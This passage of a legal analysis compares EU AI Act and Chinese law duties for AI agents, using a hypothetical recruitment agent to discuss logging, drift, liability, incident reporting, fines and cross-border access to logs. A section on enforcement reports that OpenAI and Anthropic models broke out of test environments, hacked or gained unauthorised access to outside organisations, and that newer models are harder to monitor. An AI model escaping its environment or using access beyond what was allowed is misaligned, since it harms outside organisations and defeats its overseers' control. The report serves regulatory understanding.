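2. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.
3. A provider that can't trace how the agent's behaviour has changed can't tell whether it has reached that point, although Article 12 requires logs that help to identify it.
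4. The provider therefore can't show that the agent in use still matches the one it assessed.

"Currently" refers to the state of the technology. These AI Act requirements don't apply to recruitment agents until December 2027, so the agents can't be breaching them yet.

The best objection is that Shortlane can check results without tracing causes. Suppose it runs the same 200 CVs through each customer's copy of the agent every week. If 60 score above 6 at launch and only 30 do nine weeks later, Shortlane can see that the agent has changed and suspend it, even if nobody knows what caused the change. For many purposes, the law requires the provider to notice the change, not to explain it.

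But the test detects only changes that affect the applicants in it. If none of the 200 applicants attended the technical college, the agent could exclude the college's graduates while the weekly total stayed at 60. Shortlane would also have to test every customer's copy with that customer's memory, since testing a fresh copy would miss the drift.

So the argument is right about agents whose changes don't show up in either the logs or the tests, but it depends on those changes being untraceable and doesn't show that agents in general can't comply. Shortlane can keep the model version fixed, approve each tool and clear the memory after every application. The search results will still vary from week to week, but a different web page is new input, not a modification of the agent. Customers would lose an agent that learns their preferences, but that may matter little in recruitment, where past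 preferences can include past discrimination.

### How Chinese law divides the duties

Chinese measures assign duties to the companies that provide a service, the platforms that distribute its output and the people who use it. Under the generative AI measures, a company that offers a service to the public is responsible for the content, even if it gets the model from another company through an API. The company must also act against users who break the law with its service. The labelling measures require platforms to check uploaded files for signs of AI generation, and users to declare AI-generated content when they publish it.

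Most of these duties probably don't apply to Maasvliet's internal agent in Suzhou, but the PIPL does. Maasvliet decides why and how to use applicants' data, so it is responsible to them. If Shortlane only processes the data on Maasvliet's behalf, Article 21 requires the two companies to have an agreement and Maasvliet to supervise the processing. Shortlane may not pass the work on to another company without Maasvliet's consent. Sending a prompt that contains a CV to Corvane's servers probably requires that consent each time.

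On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published an opinion on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. Its 24 articles guide judges in applying existing law. The lawyer Sarah Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes before the opinion.

Article 3 makes fault the default. Unless a law provides for liability without fault or presumes fault, a company is liable only if it was at fault. Judges should consider:

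- the setting in which the AI operates, its degree of autonomy, its transparency, and the likely risks and their reach;
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

Autonomy is one of several factors in the duty of care, and the opinion does not state that the duty grows with it. Autonomy can affect companies differently. Shortlane may need to take more precautions if an agent acts alone. Maasvliet has less control over each step, which could count in its favour, but it chose to let the agent send rejections without approval.

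A fault-based claim can be hard to win. In a case described by Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus and "promised" to pay ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim in January 2026. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the court found no fault after considering whether the provider had strictly reviewed illegal content, warned users about the tool's limits and taken practical steps to improve accuracy.

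An applicant in Suzhou would have a better case than the chatbot's user, who could look up the address, because the applicant never saw the web page. Article 69 of the PIPL also presumes fault when the handling of personal information causes harm, so Maasvliet would have to prove that it had done nothing wrong. The court's opinion leaves such presumptions in place. Maasvliet could have required a simple identity check, so blaming the software for the decision would be a poor defence.

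Article 7 adds a rule for generated content that harms someone's reputation or privacy. A provider of generative AI becomes liable if it fails to act in time after the person sends a notice with initial evidence and their real identity. This rule suits cases where a public chatbot keeps repeating a false accusation. It would help a job applicant less, because he can't report a summary that only recruiters see.

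The rules for physical products are stricter. Sun Haoliang, a law professor, writes in *Legal Daily* that self-driving cars and similar products fall under product liability, which depends mainly on whether the product was defective. Judges consider its purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user had. If a defect and a driver's mistake together cause an accident, victims can sue both the driver and the manufacturer or seller, according to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*. In a guiding case from February, China's top court held that drivers remain liable even if they leave the driver's seat with an assistance system switched on, as Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports.

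The opinion has an open-source exception for tool suppliers, somewhat like the EU's. According to a *People's Court Daily* summary, judges may find a developer not liable if it offered code modules free and open source and disclosed their functions and security risks. The rule is in the part on intellectual property, so it may not protect the maker of a free search tool that confuses two applicants. Fang Jianzhong, a law professor in Hangzhou, thinks the standard for fault and the limits of exemptions for open and closed models are both still too hard to apply.

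### When agents leave the checking to each other

Agents that share a task could also leave work unchecked if each one relies on another to check it. This would resemble what psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility", people's tendency to do less when others could also act.

The rejection at 02:14 fits this pattern. The orchestrator passed on the web page without checking whose it was, and the scoring sub-agent used it as if it had been checked. The delegation chain in the log would show this handoff, but it wouldn't make either agent check whose page it was.

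Shortlane could have the orchestrator confirm that each page is about the applicant, and have the harness withhold any page without that confirmation. Shortlane should test this check before relying on it, because the orchestrator can make mistakes too. The check would not make the orchestrator legally responsible. If it confirmed a page about a different Ines Duarte, Shortlane would still be the provider, and Maasvliet would still owe the applicant an answer.

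## Who can demand the records, and what are the penalties?

Once the high-risk duties apply, the Dutch market surveillance authority will be able to require Shortlane to hand over the log of Ines Duarte's rejection. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to that authority, but the Act gives Duarte no right to see the log herself. In Suzhou, Chinese inspectors can already demand many of Maasvliet's records. A company may need a Chinese authority's permission to give an EU authority a log stored in China.

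### What EU authorities can demand

Under Article 21, a provider must give an authority access to the logs the provider controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. The authority also has the general powers in the EU's market surveillance regulation, which the AI Act extends to deployers. It can demand documents and data from Maasvliet, inspect offices without warning, and buy products under a cover identity. An official could subscribe to Shortlane's agent under a false name and send it invented CVs, much as Privacy International did with its trial accounts.

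The authority gets full access to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system where its tasks require it. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has already exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

Shortlane's source code would show how the harness checks permissions and whether it verifies a web page. It would reveal little about why Duarte got 5.4, because Corvane's model produced that score. If a national authority can't finish an investigation without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant.

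If Corvane sold a recruitment agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise that agent directly. The Omnibus gave the Office this power over most systems whose maker also developed the model, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. The national authority still supervises Shortlane's agent because Shortlane bought its model from someone else.

Bodies that enforce equality law can also get the documentation, but since the Omnibus they must request it through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation isn't enough to determine whether the agent discriminates, these bodies can ask that authority to organise tests of the agent.

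If the authority finds that the agent breaks the rules, it must give Shortlane no more than 15 working days to correct or withdraw the agent. If Shortlane misses the deadline, the authority can take the agent off the national market.

### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents without waiting for a request. The deadline runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

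| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |

These are maximum periods. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first.

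Suppose in 2028 Maasvliet discovers that the agent often rejects applicants with common Moroccan surnames, because the web search finds more namesakes for them. This could be indirect discrimination under EU law, so it would probably be a serious incident. Maasvliet must immediately inform Shortlane and then the authority, and Shortlane must report the incident within 15 days. If the agent has done the same to applicants in several member states, the incident may be a widespread infringement, which Shortlane must report within two days.

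Under Article 73, Shortlane must tell the authority before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, even though it will want to fix the search at once. The safest course is to stop the agent, save a copy with its memory and logs, inform the authority and then fix the search.

It is less clear whether Shortlane would have to report one mix-up like Duarte's. Read literally, the definition of a serious incident covers any malfunction that leads to a breach of the GDPR, because the GDPR protects a fundamental right. Authorities would then receive reports about trivial errors. A sensible threshold would consider how many people the error affected and how badly, but the definition has no such threshold for fundamental rights.

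The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on reporting serious incidents by August 2025. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft. The draft covers what counts as a serious incident, how to assess whether the AI system caused it and when a provider becomes "aware" of it. It includes a reporting template, separate from the one for general-purpose models. According to the bank, the reporting duty for systems like Shortlane's starts in December 2027.

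### How high the fines are

Breaching the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including logging, transparency and oversight, can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The often-quoted maximum of 7% applies only to prohibited practices, such as emotion recognition at work.

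The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger companies, except in fines for prohibited practices. The table assumes that Shortlane is a small company with a turnover of €20 million and that Maasvliet is a large one with a turnover of €400 million.

| Breach | Maximum for Shortlane | Maximum for Maasvliet |
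|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice (AI Act) | €1.4 million | €35 million |
| High-risk duties (AI Act) | €600,000 | €15 million |
| Misleading an authority (AI Act) | €200,000 | €7.5 million |
| Individual rights or data transfers (GDPR) | €20 million | €20 million |

The figure in the GDPR row is so high because that law sets no lower maximum for small companies. An actual fine would usually be far below any of these figures. Under the AI Act, authorities must consider, among other things, how many people the breach harmed, whether the company was negligent and whether it reported the problem itself.

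The list of breaches that carry the 3% maximum doesn't include Article 86, on explanations, or Article 73, on incidents. Member states must set their own penalties for these, so the fine for refusing an explanation could differ between Rotterdam and Antwerp. But the AI Office can impose the 3% maximum for any breach by the providers it supervises directly. If Corvane sold its own agent and reported an incident late, it would risk a much higher fine than Shortlane might for the same delay.

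The GDPR is therefore the more serious threat for explanations and automated decisions, and authorities already enforce it. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. Software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit, and the company didn't adequately explain the decisions when those customers asked. In 2021 Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because its riders had no proper way to get a human to review automated decisions about them. Both fines came years before authorities can fine anyone over a recruitment agent that breaches Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act.

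### When a court asks for the evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies through national law, covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. It lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving it was at fault. They still have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between the two, but the directive makes this easier when the manufacturer holds the evidence.

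Suppose an AI agent that manages a house's heating raises the water temperature at night and a resident is scalded in the shower. The resident's claim could proceed like this:

1. **Plausibility.** The resident presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the medical report and the thermostat's display.
2. **Disclosure.** At the resident's request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as the agent's log. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
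3. **Presumption.** If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. **Rebuttal.** The manufacturer can still try to prove that the agent worked properly.

This presumption covers the defect but doesn't automatically extend to the cause of the injury. Once a product is shown to be defective, though, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect, as scalding is of overheated water.

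A court can't order a manufacturer to disclose a log it never kept, but under the directive the court may have to presume that the product was defective. It must do so if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A recital mentions products that lack the means to log their operation although the law requires it. For an agent outside the AI Act's high-risk category, there may be no logging requirement. The resident could then ask the court to presume a defect because the agent is too complex for an outsider to analyse, but would first have to show that a defect was likely.

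Duarte can't claim for the lost job under the directive, because it covers injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, but not lost earnings on their own. Medically recognised psychological harm also counts, but a disappointing letter rarely causes it. She could instead claim damages from Maasvliet under the GDPR.

*Meister* (2012) may help a job applicant who suspects discrimination. The employer in that case had told a rejected applicant nothing about the successful candidate. The CJEU held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could treat the employer's complete refusal to disclose it as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. An employer that refuses to say anything about its AI agent's log takes a similar risk.

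### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, including their source code. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

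The evaluation unit had 36 people just before these powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people and had opened a channel for whistleblowers. In August the Commission sent its first requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

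The most closely watched requests concern two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. According to Euronext, both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

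The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

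These questions are about whether the companies assessed and reduced the risks of their models. They are not based on Articles 12 to 14, which cover high-risk systems, so if either company were fined, Shortlane would learn little about what its own log must contain.

The legal basis is also disputed. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption is weaker if a model was already on the market. Stan reports that one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, so its release date could matter a great deal.

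Several civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, have urged EU leaders to use all of the Act's enforcement powers. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, the groups also object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those claims. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are an example of this problem, because the AI Office is asking the companies under suspicion to describe what happened.

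### Inspections and penalties in China

Chinese regulators can inspect a company even if there has been no incident or complaint. Under the PIPL, they may question staff, copy contracts and records, and examine equipment. The police also check whether companies keep the network logs that the Cybersecurity Law requires.

A company that has to file a recommendation algorithm must do so within ten working days of starting the service, and must update the filing if important details change. The filing describes the type of algorithm and how the company uses it. The CAC can compare the filing with how the service works, and can cancel it if the company obtained it with false information.

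Most penalties start with a warning and an order to correct the problem, and rise if the company refuses or the consequences are serious.

| Law | Breach | Usual first step | Maximum fine for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures on recommendation algorithms | No filing, or no explanation of an algorithm with a major effect on a user | Warning and order to correct | ¥100,000, with suspension of information updates |
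| Cybersecurity Law | No network logs | Warning and order to correct, possibly with a fine of ¥10,000–50,000 | ¥500,000 after refusal or harm to network security; ¥10 million for the gravest consequences |
| PIPL | Unlawful handling of personal information, including a refusal to explain | Warning and order to correct | ¥1 million after refusal; ¥50 million or 5% of turnover in serious cases |

The January 2026 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law introduced the maximum fine of ¥10 million, for cases such as an attack that disables the main functions of critical infrastructure. A pump manufacturer that lost six months of login records would risk a much smaller fine.

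The PIPL is the greater risk for Maasvliet in Suzhou. In serious cases regulators can also suspend the business concerned and fine the responsible managers up to ¥1 million each, whereas the AI Act's fines are aimed at companies. Regulators do use the higher range of PIPL fines. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about ¥8 billion under the PIPL and two other laws for unlawful data practices.

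Some Chinese penalties have been for failing to keep logs. In 2017, soon after the Cybersecurity Law took effect, police in Chongqing warned a data-centre company that had not kept users' login logs and gave it 15 days to correct this. Those logs would have shown who used a network, not what an AI system did.

Legal 500 lists the priorities of the CAC's 2026 campaign as missing filings and labels, weak security reviews, poor control of training data, and false or harmful content. In June the CAC also opened a platform where the public can report AI violations. No published penalty in China or the EU appears to have been imposed because an AI agent lacked a log of its tool calls. This is unsurprising, since neither jurisdiction yet has a rule in effect that clearly requires such a log.

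### An EU request for logs stored in China

Suppose Shortlane has a Chinese subsidiary that runs the agent for both cities and keeps all the logs in Suzhou. In 2028 the Dutch authority asks for the log of Duarte's rejection. Shortlane controls the log through its subsidiary, so the AI Act requires it to give access.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law prohibits organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the PIPL contains a similar rule for personal information. The Chinese term for law enforcement, 执法, normally includes administrative regulators, so both articles probably cover the Dutch authority. Neither article specifies which Chinese authority decides or by when.

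Shortlane could therefore break one law by obeying the other. If it refuses the Dutch request, it risks an AI Act fine of up to €600,000, based on its assumed turnover. If its subsidiary hands over the log without approval, the Data Security Law allows fines of up to ¥1 million, or up to ¥5 million and a suspension of business if the consequences are serious.

A Dutch regulator is unlikely to accept Chinese law as a complete excuse, because Shortlane chose where to keep the log. Otherwise, any provider could avoid scrutiny by storing its logs in China. A similar problem could arise in a product liability case if Chinese law stopped the manufacturer of the heating agent from disclosing its log. The court would have to decide whether the manufacturer still had the log "at its disposal". If so, the court would presume that the product was defective, even if the manufacturer was still waiting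 for Chinese approval to disclose the log.

Article 36 covers all data stored in China, not only personal data. Removing the applicants' names would help with the PIPL, but the subsidiary would still need approval to give the Dutch authority even a table of error rates.

### Limits on sending EU data to China

Shortlane should have prepared carefully before keeping Duarte's log in Suzhou. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area, and the EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate. Companies usually rely on standard contract clauses, but must also check that Chinese law doesn't undermine them.

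In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, including €485 million for unlawfully transferring European users' data to China. Staff in China had remote access to the data, and TikTok had not shown that the data had essentially the same protection there as in the EU, including from access by Chinese authorities. The authority gave TikTok six months to comply and ordered it to suspend the transfers if it didn't. TikTok announced an appeal.

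Remote access counted as a transfer, so keeping the log on a server in Rotterdam wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If an engineer at Shortlane's Chinese subsidiary opens Duarte's log on a screen to investigate a fault, that is also a transfer.

The GDPR also limits Chinese requests for records. If a Chinese regulator demanded the Rotterdam logs, Article 48 would prevent Maasvliet from sending them on the basis of that order alone. The transfer would need an international agreement or another basis under the GDPR.

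### What separate storage solves

The simplest solution is to keep the Rotterdam logs in the EU and the Suzhou logs in China, and to let only local staff open them. The Dutch authority could then get Duarte's log without involving China, and a Chinese inspector could get the log of a Suzhou application without involving the EU. Shortlane would need two sets of servers and two support teams, which is expensive for a small company. It could reduce the cost by giving engineers in the other country test cases with invented applicants.

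Separate storage doesn't help if the Dutch authority wants the Suzhou logs as well, and it might have good reason to. If a Dutch company also uses the agent for its Chinese vacancies, the AI Act may cover those decisions. The logs could also show that Shortlane knew about the problem with namesakes months before Duarte applied.

Maasvliet can prepare for part of this by having its Suzhou office send Rotterdam a monthly report on errors and complaints, without applicants' names, as part of normal quality control. The copy in Rotterdam would be stored outside China, so Maasvliet could probably give it to the Dutch authority. The reports should start before anyone investigates, because a transfer made only after a request would look like an attempt to evade Article 36. The reports also have to comply with China's ordinary rules on data exports, which are much lighter for a report without personal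 information than for a full log.

However, an error report can't replace the log. The Dutch authority might learn from the report that the agent confused eleven applicants with other people in March, but it would still need Chinese approval to find out what happened to each applicant.
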